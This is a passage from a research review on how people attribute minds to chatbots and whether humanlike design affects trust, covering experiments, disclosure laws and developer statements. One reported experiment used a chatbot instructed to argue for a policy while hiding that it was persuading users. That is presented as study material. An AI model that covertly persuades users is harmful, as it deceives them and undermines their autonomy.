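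These effects are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use. Participants saw nine versions in a row, which makes the differences conspicuous and may lead them to guess what the researchers expect. Most of the gain from warmth also came between the minimal and medium levels, so participants may have been reacting more to an unusually cold chatbot than to a warm one. The Italian result is evidence against this, since the factual version there did about as well as the default. Kadambi and colleagues also suggest that friendliness without competence makes a chatbot seem less human, but the statistical interaction that would show this was not significant (p = 0.15).

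The conversation topic, which the researchers assigned at random, also affected how humanlike the chatbot seemed. Participants who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated it as more humanlike than those who discussed biology or American history, with averages of 4.09 and 3.32 in the warmth and competence group, and 3.92 and 3.24 in the empathy group. Trust did not differ detectably by topic. The topic could have worked partly by changing what the chatbot wrote, since a question about a breakup invites a different kind of reply from one about cell division.

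### Reading examples and having a conversation

If topic matters this much, two people could form different impressions of the same chatbot by using it for different things. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026), in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, found something like this in four experiments with ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's LLaMA. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's replies, and others talked to one. Afterwards people credited the chatbots with more agency and, in some of the experiments, more experience. Reading examples sometimes had more effect than talking to a chatbot.

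QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), a summary of this research for general readers, offers an explanation. Many participants who chose their own questions asked plain factual ones, as they would with a search engine, and so saw little of what the chatbot could do. The preselected examples included humour and creative writing. This fits Kang's finding that an emphasis on knowledge is associated with less perceived consciousness. It also means a demonstration can give a stronger impression of a mind than everyday use would.

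People who had used chatbots more before the study attributed more mind to them, as did people who anthropomorphize more in general. In Kang's sample, people who knew more about LLMs thought it likelier that an AI could be conscious. But neither result shows that familiarity is the cause, since people who find chatbots lifelike may use them more. An earlier paper from the group, *brief exposure increases mind perception to chatgpt* (2023), appeared four months after ChatGPT's release. A brief demonstration would probably change fewer people's views today, when most people have seen what a chatbot can do.

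*Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs's 2025 doctoral thesis, covers eleven experiments on how people see minds in AI. In one study, lonelier people credited LLMs with more experience but not more agency, though this depended on how much they had used such models before. This fits the earlier proposal that the wish for company mainly affects how much experience people attribute. Exposure to LLMs also led people to rate their own agency and experience higher, and made them less inclined to think of these capacities as uniquely human.

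### Speech and the word "I"

Schroeder and Epley found that a human voice made words seem to come from a human mind. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested whether a synthetic voice has a similar effect on people who know they are using a machine. The 2,165 American participants clicked on 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. A simulated LLM gave everyone the same answers, either as text alone or as text also read aloud by a synthetic female voice. Each answer opened with "Here's what I found" for half the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the rest.

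Adding the voice raised anthropomorphism scores by about 0.7 points on a scale from 5 to 25, or roughly 0.17 standard deviations. Using "I" had no detectable effect on them. But this was a weak test of first-person language, because only the opening phrase differed, participants saw it 20 times, and "the system found" already describes the system as an agent. The first person suggests a mind much more strongly when a chatbot tells the user "I hope to hear how the interview goes."

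People who heard the voice also rated the answers as slightly more accurate, but the published standard error for this result, 0.004, looks too small. Participants differed widely in how accurate they generally found the answers, with an estimated variance of 2.44, so the standard error of the voice coefficient should be at least √(2.44/2165), or 0.034. With this larger figure, the coefficient of 0.10 is still about three standard errors from zero, so it remains statistically significant. In the same analysis, the use of "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers less so, but the coefficients are only 0.05 and −0.04. These effects are doubtful if their standard errors are also too small.

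The voice did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they planned to check the answers elsewhere. People with higher anthropomorphism scores did find the system more trustworthy, but this correlation doesn't establish that seeing the system as humanlike leads to trust, particularly as competence is one of the five items in the anthropomorphism score. The null result for the voice doesn't rule out such an effect either. Even if the whole correlation were causal, the study would have about a one in three chance of missing the increase in trust from such a small rise in anthropomorphism.

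Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, reanalysed data from 1,485 of these participants, so their results are not an independent replication. The voice again slightly raised anthropomorphism and perceived accuracy, by similar amounts in every generation. Using "I" again had no effect on anthropomorphism, and its apparent effects on accuracy and risk did not reappear. On individual anthropomorphism items, the voice raised ratings of competence and human-likeness but not of consciousness, and those two effects were no longer significant after the researchers controlled for education, race, ethnicity and gender.

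Participants aged 18 to 26 scored 1.6 points lower on anthropomorphism than those aged 58 to 77, a difference about three times the effect of the voice in this sample. They also found the system less trustworthy and its answers less accurate. But the oldest group, despite its higher anthropomorphism scores, rated the answers as less accurate than average too. Older participants were more likely to say they would check answers about health and medication, and less likely to say so for cooking, careers and travel. This suggests that whether people check an answer may depend more on what they could lose if it is wrong than on how human the system seems.

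Participants also explained whether they thought the system was like a real person. One wrote, "No it's more like a search engine." Those who heard the voice were more likely to comment on the system's conversational style and on whether it seemed robotic. A voice gives people more evidence to judge by, and some of that evidence can make the system seem less like a person.

### What chatbots write and when

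In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots produce humanlike cues in conversation. They tracked 14 behaviours in four groups: presenting as a person (which includes using the word "I"), claiming a body, expressing internal states such as emotions, and building a relationship with the user. The wish to hear about the interview would count several times, since it uses "I", expresses a hope and suggests that the relationship will continue.

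The researchers had one LLM play the user in 960 five-exchange conversations with each of four models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large). Three other LLMs labelled humanlike behaviours in the replies, and a behaviour counted as present when at least two of them found it. For first-person pronouns, the researchers used a simple count instead. All four models showed a similar mix of behaviours, and relationship-building behaviours were the most frequent type. Only first-person pronouns and validation of the user appeared in more than half of each model's messages. These frequencies probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the opening messages to draw out humanlike replies, for example by asking what the chatbot had most enjoyed as a child.

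For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the conversations containing the behaviour first showed it after the first exchange. A single-question test would miss these cases, but they don't show that chatbots become more humanlike as a conversation goes on. If a rare behaviour were equally likely in all five exchanges, it would first appear in one of the last four about 80% of the time.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a reply was more likely to contain a humanlike behaviour if the previous reply did. They suggest that one such reply may set a pattern for the next. The subject of the conversation could also explain this. Conversations about friendship and life coaching contained the most humanlike behaviour, and a conversation about loneliness may call for emotional language in every reply, whatever the previous one contained.

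To check that people respond to these behaviours, the researchers had 1,101 participants talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They instructed one version to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On a five-point scale of humanlikeness, participants rated the first version 4.0 on average and the second 3.25. A randomly chosen user of the first version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the second about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

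Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph, and a program estimated how far their wording treated it as human. The difference was statistically significant but tiny: a user of the more humanlike version would score higher than a user of the other version only about 52% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. People's ratings of the chatbot changed much more.

### How the cues compare

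The table gives each effect on humanlikeness as a share of the rating scale's full range. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different scales and some changed the chatbot far more than others did.

| Change | Study | Effect on humanlikeness | Effect on perceived mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal instead of minimal warmth | Kadambi and colleagues | 22% | seemed to share feelings more |
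| Many humanlike behaviours instead of few | Ibrahim and colleagues | 19% | not measured separately |
| Personal instead of factual topic | Kadambi and colleagues | 11–13% | seemed to share feelings more and take the user's perspective better |
| Name, informal style, varied response speed and warmth together | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | 10% | none detected on consciousness or intelligence |
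| Maximal instead of minimal affective empathy | Kadambi and colleagues | 8% | seemed to share feelings more |
| Maximal instead of minimal cognitive empathy | Kadambi and colleagues | 6% | seemed slightly better at taking the user's perspective |
| Synthetic voice added to text | *Believing Anthropomorphism* | 4% | none detected on consciousness in the reanalysis |
| "I" instead of "the system" | *Believing Anthropomorphism* | none detected | none detected on consciousness in the reanalysis |
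| Maximal instead of minimal competence | Kadambi and colleagues | none detected | seemed better at taking the user's perspective |
| Relational instead of factual or default style | Dolan | higher | more experience |
| Reading examples or chatting | Jacobs and colleagues | not measured separately | more agency, sometimes more experience |

The researchers controlled all of these changes, so the results can support causal claims. This isn't true of self-reflection, expressed emotion and knowledge in Kang's passages, or of differences between countries and generations. Conversation flow, which users mentioned most often, is also unproven as a cause. To test it, researchers would have to make a chatbot lose track of the conversation or change the subject abruptly while keeping its warmth and accuracy the same.

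Warmth is the best-supported cause of seeing more experience in a chatbot, with evidence from both the Italian experiment and Kadambi's. The evidence on agency is weaker and comes mainly from the exposure experiments and the finding that competent versions seemed to understand the user better. Many studies asked only how humanlike the chatbot was, and the answers could reflect agency, experience or just natural phrasing.

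## Experiments that change what people are told about the system

Some researchers keep the system the same and change only what they tell people about it. This avoids a problem with comparing a warm chatbot to a cold one, which is that the two use different words, and almost any difference in wording could explain why people rate them differently. Researchers might tell the user with the cover letter that her chatbot is a writing companion, or that it is a program for predicting text. If the description changes how much mind she sees in the chatbot, advertisements, news stories and warning labels could too.

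### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports two large tests of such descriptions. The first, in November 2024, produced the ratings of LLMs by 470 US adults described earlier. Before participants gave those ratings, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos about LLMs or no video. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three shared the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. In the part that differed, the machine video explained how LLMs generate text, the tool video covered the tasks they are suited to, and the companion video presented them as possible social partners with agency and intentions. The three versions draw on Dennett's intentional stance and its mechanical and functional alternatives.

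Participants rated 40 capacities, which a factor analysis sorted into groups that the researchers called cognitive, emotional and physiological. The names are imprecise, since the emotional group includes having thoughts, intentions and free will.

| Rating of LLMs, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups | Difference as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 | 6% |
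| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 | 9% |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 | 9% |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 | none detected |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 | 8% |

Judging from the published intervals, the overall difference of 0.36 points is a little over 0.4 standard deviations. A randomly chosen viewer of the companion video would give a higher average rating than someone from another group about 62% of the time. This effect is modest, and much smaller than that of maximal warmth in Kadambi's experiment.

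A video that presents LLMs as companions with intentions also hints at the answers the researchers might want. Chen and colleagues checked for this by leaving out ratings of the five capacities the video had mentioned, and the effect remained. So participants weren't just repeating what they had heard, though anyone who guessed the study's purpose could have raised the other ratings to match.

The machine and tool videos did not have the opposite effect. Those two groups together averaged about 2.39, barely below the 2.44 of people who saw no video. The three-factor theory predicts that knowing how a system works should reduce mind attribution, but a short lesson on mechanisms evidently wasn't enough, even for cognitive capacities, where ratings had plenty of room to fall. Perhaps most participants already thought of LLMs as machines or tools and so learned little from the videos.

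Trust followed a different pattern from mind attribution. People trusted the outputs of LLMs most after the tool video (4.77) and least after the companion video (4.31), a gap of 8% of the scale, with the other two groups in between. The companion group should have had the highest trust if seeing more of a mind always led to more trust. But the tool video was about what LLMs are good for, which could raise trust without changing mind attribution. People who saw the tool or machine video also felt more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, against 4.70 with no video).

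In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and ten of the capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings, by an amount not detectably different from the first time. Ratings of cognitive capacities were lower overall than nine months earlier (5.22 against 5.58), perhaps because people had become more familiar with LLMs. But the researchers had screened the first sample by knowledge of AI and the second by how often people used LLMs, so the drop may instead reflect differences between the people in the two samples.

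### Do the videos change what people do?

The second study also tested reliance. Participants answered eight difficult questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with a prepared answer from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves.

Participants chose the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% after no video. These differences are not significant. The companion video made people see more of a mind in LLMs, but it did not make them noticeably more likely to follow an LLM's answers.

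The machine video did change how people treated contradictions. Every group agreed with Theta less often when its answer contradicted itself, but agreement fell by about 30 percentage points after the machine video (from 87% to 57%) and by roughly 20 points in the other groups. This shift is larger than any of the differences in ratings, although it applies only to answers that contradict themselves.

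The experiment also doesn't show that the machine group judged better. Half of the self-contradicting answers were correct, so people who rejected more of them would have rejected some correct ones too. Treating a contradiction as a warning is still sensible for someone who can't check the facts, because outside this experiment contradictory answers are probably wrong more often than consistent ones.

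A few minutes of using Theta, which was unreliable, may have undone part of the videos' effect. In the companion group, people who rated LLMs' cognitive capacities before answering the questions gave them 5.83, while those who rated them afterward gave 5.41. The corresponding ratings in the tool group were 5.33 and 4.79. Across all four groups the difference was not significant, so these two results could be due to chance.

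### Descriptions in the news

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) used material closer to ordinary journalism than researchers' carefully matched videos are. In the first experiment, 862 people in Germany read an article about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than physicians did. Each version of the article stressed either the benefits or the risks of AI, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither.

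Describing the chatbot as precise and objective raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, and describing it as warm and empathetic raised trust by 0.28, both compared with an article that used neither description. The second effect was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. The 0.48 applies only to the article about risks, because the statistical model lets the effect of the wording depend on the article's tone. In the article about benefits, the interaction coefficient of −0.48 cancels it, so the estimated effect is zero. The researchers treat the first result as a general benefit of machinelike wording, but the wording seems to have reassured only readers who had just read about risks.

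Many participants also seem to have clicked through the questionnaire. The researchers originally planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but that would have removed 73.5% of participants. They reasonably relaxed the rule to five or more blocks before analysing the data.

In the second experiment, 868 people asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Half used Kai, which had a human avatar and a warm style, and the rest used InfoBot, which had a chip icon and a concise style. Kai's users felt a stronger personal connection than InfoBot's users, by 0.54 points, but their trust was not significantly different (−0.15). The chatbots differed in writing style as well as in name and picture, so the experiment can't show the effect of the name and picture alone.

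Kai gave people a stronger sense that someone was there, and people who felt this more strongly trusted the chatbot more. A mediation analysis estimated that this alone would have raised trust by about 0.26 points, but something else about Kai lowered trust and cancelled the gain. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that people can feel connected to a chatbot and still be cautious about relying on it. However, the study did not randomly assign the sense of presence, so people who like chatbots may have reported both more presence and more trust.

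### Labelling the partner as human

A more drastic change is to tell people that the chatbot is a person. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots about subjects such as work, health and social life. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. According to Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, participants wrote more to Sam, found the conversation more comforting and thought Sam had more agency and experience. They did not find Sam significantly more trustworthy, and they rated D12 slightly friendlier.

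Most participants suspected that both were chatbots. Laban concludes that the introduction produced the effect whether or not people believed it. This would fit the social-rules account, but participants who suspected a chatbot may still have thought Sam could be human. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that Sam is human has a reason to be polite and forthcoming, and to give Sam a higher score for having feelings. Because the sample was so small, the few who did believe the introduction could also account for much of the difference. A better test would ask each person how likely it was that Sam was human, then check whether the effect remains among those who put the chance near zero.

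Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, more thoroughly separated what participants were told about their partner from what the partner said. In their second study, 334 German students exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers were all prepared beforehand, some by real students and others by PaLM 2, a Google model instructed to answer as fictional students. The researchers told half the participants that the partner was human and half that it was an AI, regardless of which was true.

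People who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to it afterwards than people who thought it was human, averaging 3.72 compared with 4.17 on a nine-step scale. The difference is 6% of the scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Those who thought it was an AI also wrote shorter answers, at 182 words compared with 198. But closeness grew during the conversation in both groups, by 1.03 steps with the AI label and 1.21 with the human label, so most of the growth did not depend on believing the partner was human.

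The paper's title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". Among people who thought their partner was human, the AI's answers produced more closeness than human answers (4.48 against 3.85). But the statistical test of whether this advantage depended on the label was not significant (p = 0.155). The label may also have changed what the answers meant to readers. One topic was the most treasured memory of one's life, which most people would assume a program can't have, so labelling the AI honestly made some of its answers look like fiction.

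Rachel Metzgar of Princeton has used this method with people in a brain scanner. *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, a set of slides on work still in preparation, describes 23 people who each had 40 spoken conversations with partners labelled human or AI. All the partners were the same AI with the same instructions. Participants said more to the partners labelled human and rated those conversations higher for quality and connection.

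However, they used more words about mental states with the partners labelled AI. We would expect the opposite if people talk about minds mainly to those they think have them. People may spell out what they think and want when they doubt that their partner understands. Only three of the 12 language measures on the slide differed significantly, each with a p-value between 0.02 and 0.05, so any single difference is weak evidence.

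These results agree with the 2003 and 2006 experiments described earlier, in which people made more social effort with partners they believed to be human. But these results are less informative about mind attribution, which Warren-Smith's team measured in only 22 people. Kleinert's main measure was closeness, and people can feel less close to a partner either because they think it has no feelings or because they dislike AI.

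### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Lawmakers have begun to require something like Kleinert's AI label. New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. As enacted, it requires operators to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The opening notice is needed only once a day. California's Senate Bill 243, enacted in 2025, is narrower. It requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Operators have to repeat the notice every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break, only for users they know to be minors. Both laws also require procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

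Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a label in the week before the rule took effect. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a particular government policy. A third saw no label. Another third saw a notice before the chat and a banner throughout it, both stating that the content was AI-generated. The rest saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

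The plain label made no practical difference. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without it and by 13.1 points with it, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also did not meaningfully change how warmly people felt toward the chatbot. Of those who saw it, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, since at least 98% said so even without a label. Disclosing the instructions, which people could not have guessed so easily, cut the change in opinion to 6.3 points and made people feel about 5 points colder toward the chatbot than those who saw only the label.

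Kleinert's label had an effect because participants would otherwise have believed their partner was human. A reminder to someone who has chosen to use a companion chatbot is much more like the label in the British experiment, which is a reason to doubt that reminders will change much for most adults. However, the chatbot in that experiment argued about policy for a few minutes, which is very different from one that a person confides in every night, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not ask how much of a mind people saw in the policy chatbot.

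Reminders can also work by making people think about something they already know. In *Products as Pals* (2017), Mourey, Olson and Yoon found that engaging with a humanlike product could give some relief to people who had felt socially excluded. Afterward, they were less inclined to compensate for the exclusion, for example by exaggerating how many social connections they had. Reminding them that the product wasn't alive weakened this effect. Participants presumably already knew that a household product isn't alive, so the reminder must have worked by bringing that fact to mind.

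This finding can support either side of the argument over the laws. If reminders weaken the appeal of a humanlike product, they may help people who have come to depend on a chatbot. But in the experiment, they reduced the comfort that such a product gave to people who had just felt left out.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo make a similar objection in an opinion article of February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* explains their reasoning. People in relationships with chatbots generally know that the chatbot isn't human and become attached anyway, so a reminder tells them nothing new. Some confide in it because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to increase closeness. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment it is meant to prevent. It could also hurt users who draw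 support from a chatbot and are already sad that it isn't a person. The researchers warn that, in the most extreme case, a reminder might contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wishes to join the chatbot in its own reality.

The first step of this argument has good support, including the finding that nearly everyone in the British experiment knew what they were talking to. The claim about confiding has weaker support, because Warren-Smith's participants wrote more to the supposed human, and Kleinert's wrote longer answers when they thought a person would read them. But those were first meetings with a stranger who had no power over them. A teenager who fears what classmates will say may well prefer a machine.

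The warning that reminders could harm isolated users is plausible but has not been tested directly. Laestadius, quoted by UW-Milwaukee, says researchers need to find out when to send reminders and when to pause them. According to Michigan State University (2026), the two researchers also want to know how best to phrase reminders and how they affect emotional dependence. A trial could randomly assign consenting users of a companion chatbot to receive reminders or not for several weeks, with careful monitoring for distress. It would have to recruit lonely people in particular, because an average over all users could hide harm to a few.

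The form of the reminder may also matter. A company can display a banner, or the chatbot can say in its own replies that it is an AI. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had 628 Americans rate simulated conversations between users and chatbots, some of which included such statements. Raters liked those chatbots less and were less willing to rely on them for information, but the study found no significant effect on how humanlike the chatbots seemed. The raters were reading the conversations rather than taking part in them, however. A remark that seems stiff in a transcript might bother the user less, or more if it interrupts a painful story.

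### What developers say they choose

Developers decide how a chatbot describes itself long before a law requires them to add a banner. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (June 2025), Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, distinguished whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems to users, which OpenAI can influence through training. Jang wrote that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm and helpful by default without suggesting that it has an inner life. It could use everyday words such as "think" and "remember", which make the system easier to understand, but should not have an invented life story, romantic interests or a fear of death, because these could encourage confusion and unhealthy dependence.

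This is harder to apply than it sounds. Jang accepted that ChatGPT might answer "How are you?" by saying it is doing well, since that is ordinary small talk and constant reminders that it is only an LLM become tiresome. By the same standard, the chatbot in the earlier example could wish the user good luck with the interview. Saying that it hopes to hear how the interview goes is more doubtful, because this implies that the chatbot has a desire of its own.

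Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, went further in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (August 2025). He expected that developers would soon be able to build AI that convincingly seems conscious, mostly by combining existing techniques such as long-term memory, an expressive personality and claims about its own experience. His argument doesn't depend on whether such AI would really be conscious. If enough people believe it is, he argued, some will become unhealthily attached to it and others will campaign for AI to have rights. He therefore said that developers should leave out features that make AI seem conscious, avoid encouraging the idea that it is, and design moments that remind users what the system is.

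A chatbot built on this advice would have to deny having experiences when a user asks. But consciousness has no agreed definition or test, as Jang's essay points out, so OpenAI's guidance at the time was that the model should explain this instead of answering yes or no. Jang conceded that ChatGPT often just said no. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo argue more generally that an AI system should prompt emotional reactions that fit its real capacities and moral status. On that view, a design can mislead people by making a system seem to have less of a mind than it has, as well as more.

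The open answer, like a questionnaire about consciousness, may give users an idea they hadn't considered, and someone already attached to a chatbot could easily take "nobody knows" to mean "perhaps". A flat denial avoids this but may not change many minds. Chen's machine video explained at some length how LLMs work, but it barely lowered the ratings of people who mostly doubted already that LLMs have feelings. The experiments on chatbot style suggest that making a chatbot less warm would do more to reduce how much feeling people see in it, but OpenAI wanted to keep the warmth.

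## Does seeing a mind make people follow the advice?

Suppose the chatbot tells the user with the cover letter to cut a paragraph she is proud of. A common worry is that humanlike design makes her more likely to give in. This assumes that a humanlike cue, such as the good-luck wish, leads her to see a mind in the chatbot, that seeing a mind leads her to trust it, and that trust leads her to cut the paragraph. Any of these steps could fail. In one experiment, the companion video made people see more of a mind in LLMs but didn't make them follow an LLM's answers more often, which counts against the sequence as a whole.

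Deference also requires a conflict between the AI's advice and the user's own judgement. If a user already meant to cut a paragraph, cutting it after the AI suggests it doesn't show that she deferred. Many experiments on trust in AI include no such conflict, so they are weak tests of whether people defer.

### A self-driving car called Iris

An early experiment that seems to support the chain used a driving simulator. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley randomly assigned 100 people to one of three cars. The first was ordinary. The second could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter followed a script to explain its features and what was about to happen. The third drove itself in the same way but had a name, Iris, and a recorded female voice that delivered the script. Participants rated the car after a drive of about six minutes. On a second drive,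 another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash designed to be practically unavoidable.

People saw more of a mind in Iris than in the nameless self-driving car, by 0.65 standard deviations, and their overall trust was 0.48 standard deviations higher. The overall trust score combines stated trust, such as willingness to give up control to the car, with reactions to the crash. Stated trust did not differ significantly between the two self-driving cars, but reactions to the crash clearly did. With Iris, people's heart rates rose less and students who watched the videos judged them less startled, a combined difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

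Staying calm in a crash is an odd measure of trust, because a steady voice might soothe people whatever they think of the car's driving. It also doesn't show that people defer to the car, since nobody had to choose between their own judgement and the car's.

The measure of mind was narrow too. Participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These are aspects of agency, and they nearly describe a good driver, so it isn't surprising that the ratings statistically explained the differences in trust. That analysis also included the ordinary car, which couldn't drive itself. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a name and a voice can make a machine seem more capable, but it doesn't show what happens when people think a machine has feelings.

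Participants also blamed Iris less for the crash than they blamed the nameless car, by 0.44 standard deviations. The crash was clearly the other driver's fault, so this doesn't show that people would forgive Iris for its own mistake. A 2016 study addressed that more directly and found that people were slower to lose trust in humanlike agents after seeing them make errors.

### Consciousness, intelligence and the size of countries

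*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports an experiment that measured advice-taking by how often people switched their answers when ChatGPT appeared to disagree with them. In the experiment, 410 US adults answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their minds. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

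Before or after this task, participants rated how conscious ChatGPT was, from 1 to 100, and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned experience, such as happiness and fear. The other ten, such as memory, planning and reasoning, concerned what the researchers called intelligence, which corresponds to agency.

In one study, people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT did not take more of its advice. The correlation was −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to just below zero. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were roughly 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. The analysis was inconclusive about whether there was a small negative correlation or none.

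The separate ratings of intelligence and experience are more informative. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. Among those who rated its experience low, a 25-point higher intelligence rating went with about 8 percentage points more switching. People who rated its experience higher switched less often. That link only just reached significance in the planned analysis (p = 0.042), but in an exploratory analysis of individual answers it was about as large as the link with intelligence. Ratings of consciousness rose with both intelligence and experience, so the two opposite links may largely have cancelled out.

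People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25), and people who said they trusted it more did take more of its advice (r = 0.41). Yet people who saw more consciousness tended to take slightly less advice (r of about -0.10). If consciousness ratings were related to advice-taking only through general trust, that correlation should have been about +0.10 (0.25 × 0.41), so something else about seeing consciousness must have offset the trust. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased, which would make it a worse source of population figures.

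The same multiplication shows that the effect on advice-taking could be small even if every link in the chain held. If a new design raised attributed consciousness by 0.4 standard deviations and both correlations were entirely causal, advice-taking would rise by 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.41, or about 0.04 standard deviations. An experiment would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that.

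These results don't show that seeing intelligence causes people to take advice, because the researchers measured people's attributions but didn't manipulate them. If ChatGPT has often helped someone, they may reasonably both rate it as more intelligent and follow its advice more. Rating ChatGPT on some of the intelligence items, such as "knowing", is also close to judging whether it will have the right answer.

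### Why switching gained nothing

Participants' own answers were right 62.70% of the time, and the advice was right 62.48% of the time. The two conflicted on 38.57% of the 40 questions, and participants switched to the advice in 58.30% of those cases, or about 9 times each. Their final answers were right 63.08% of the time. Switching therefore raised their accuracy by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra right answer for every 260 questions.

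Each question had only two options, so whenever a participant and the advice conflicted, exactly one was right. Participants were more accurate than the advice by 0.22 percentage points, or 0.09 questions out of 40, so the 15.4 conflicts must have included about 7.8 in which the participant was right and 7.7 in which the advice was. The final score rose by 0.15 questions, so the 9 switches must have included about 4.6 that corrected a mistake and 4.4 that introduced one.

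| Average per participant, out of 40 questions | Advice right, own answer wrong | Advice wrong, own answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Switches | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Share switched | 60% | 57% |

People followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. On average, a participant would have scored 62.48% by always switching to the advised answer and 62.70% by never switching. Switching only when the advice was right would have raised the score to about 82%, but participants achieved almost none of that gain. The advice came without reasons, so they had little basis for judging it.

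They thought they were hearing from ChatGPT, which would almost certainly have known more about populations than earlier participants did, so switching would have been sensible. The task is a good measure of willingness to defer, but it can't show whether people who see a mind in a chatbot defer when they shouldn't.

### More humanlike but not more trusted

In their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested whether humanlike design causes trust by varying the design of a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The study had 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The chatbot had four versions, which combined two kinds of presentation with two levels of sociability. The presentation was either machinelike or humanlike, and the humanlike version had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and varied response times. The less sociable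 chatbot gave factual replies, while the more sociable one was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted its style to the user's.

Each aspect alone raised ratings of humanlikeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Together they raised ratings by 0.386 points, almost exactly the sum of the two effects, so neither effect seems to have depended on the other.

Participants then played a game for real money. Each received 100 points and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The amount sent tripled, and the chatbot decided how much to return. A participant who sent 60 points would keep 40, and the chatbot would receive 180. She would finish with 130 if it returned half, but only 40 if it returned nothing.

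People sent almost the same amount of money to the most and least humanlike versions (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations), and the researchers could rule out a difference as large as 0.20 in either direction. They also found no overall increase in stated trust. People did write more to the most humanlike version, by 0.25 standard deviations, so the design affected how they behaved in the conversation but not how much money they risked.

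The result counts strongly against a large effect on trust, but it is a weaker test of the chain than it first appears. The change in design raised humanlikeness by only about a third of a standard deviation, and judging from the published figures, the study could have missed an increase in trust of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers also told people that the chatbot wanted to maximize its own points, and the game tested whether they expected it to be generous. Someone could sensibly send it nothing and still believe what it wrote about cooking.

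Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly, so the experiment could not test what happens when they rise. The null result on trust fits the country task, in which intelligence was the attribution that correlated positively with taking advice, and Kadambi's experiment, in which competence raised trust far more than warmth did.

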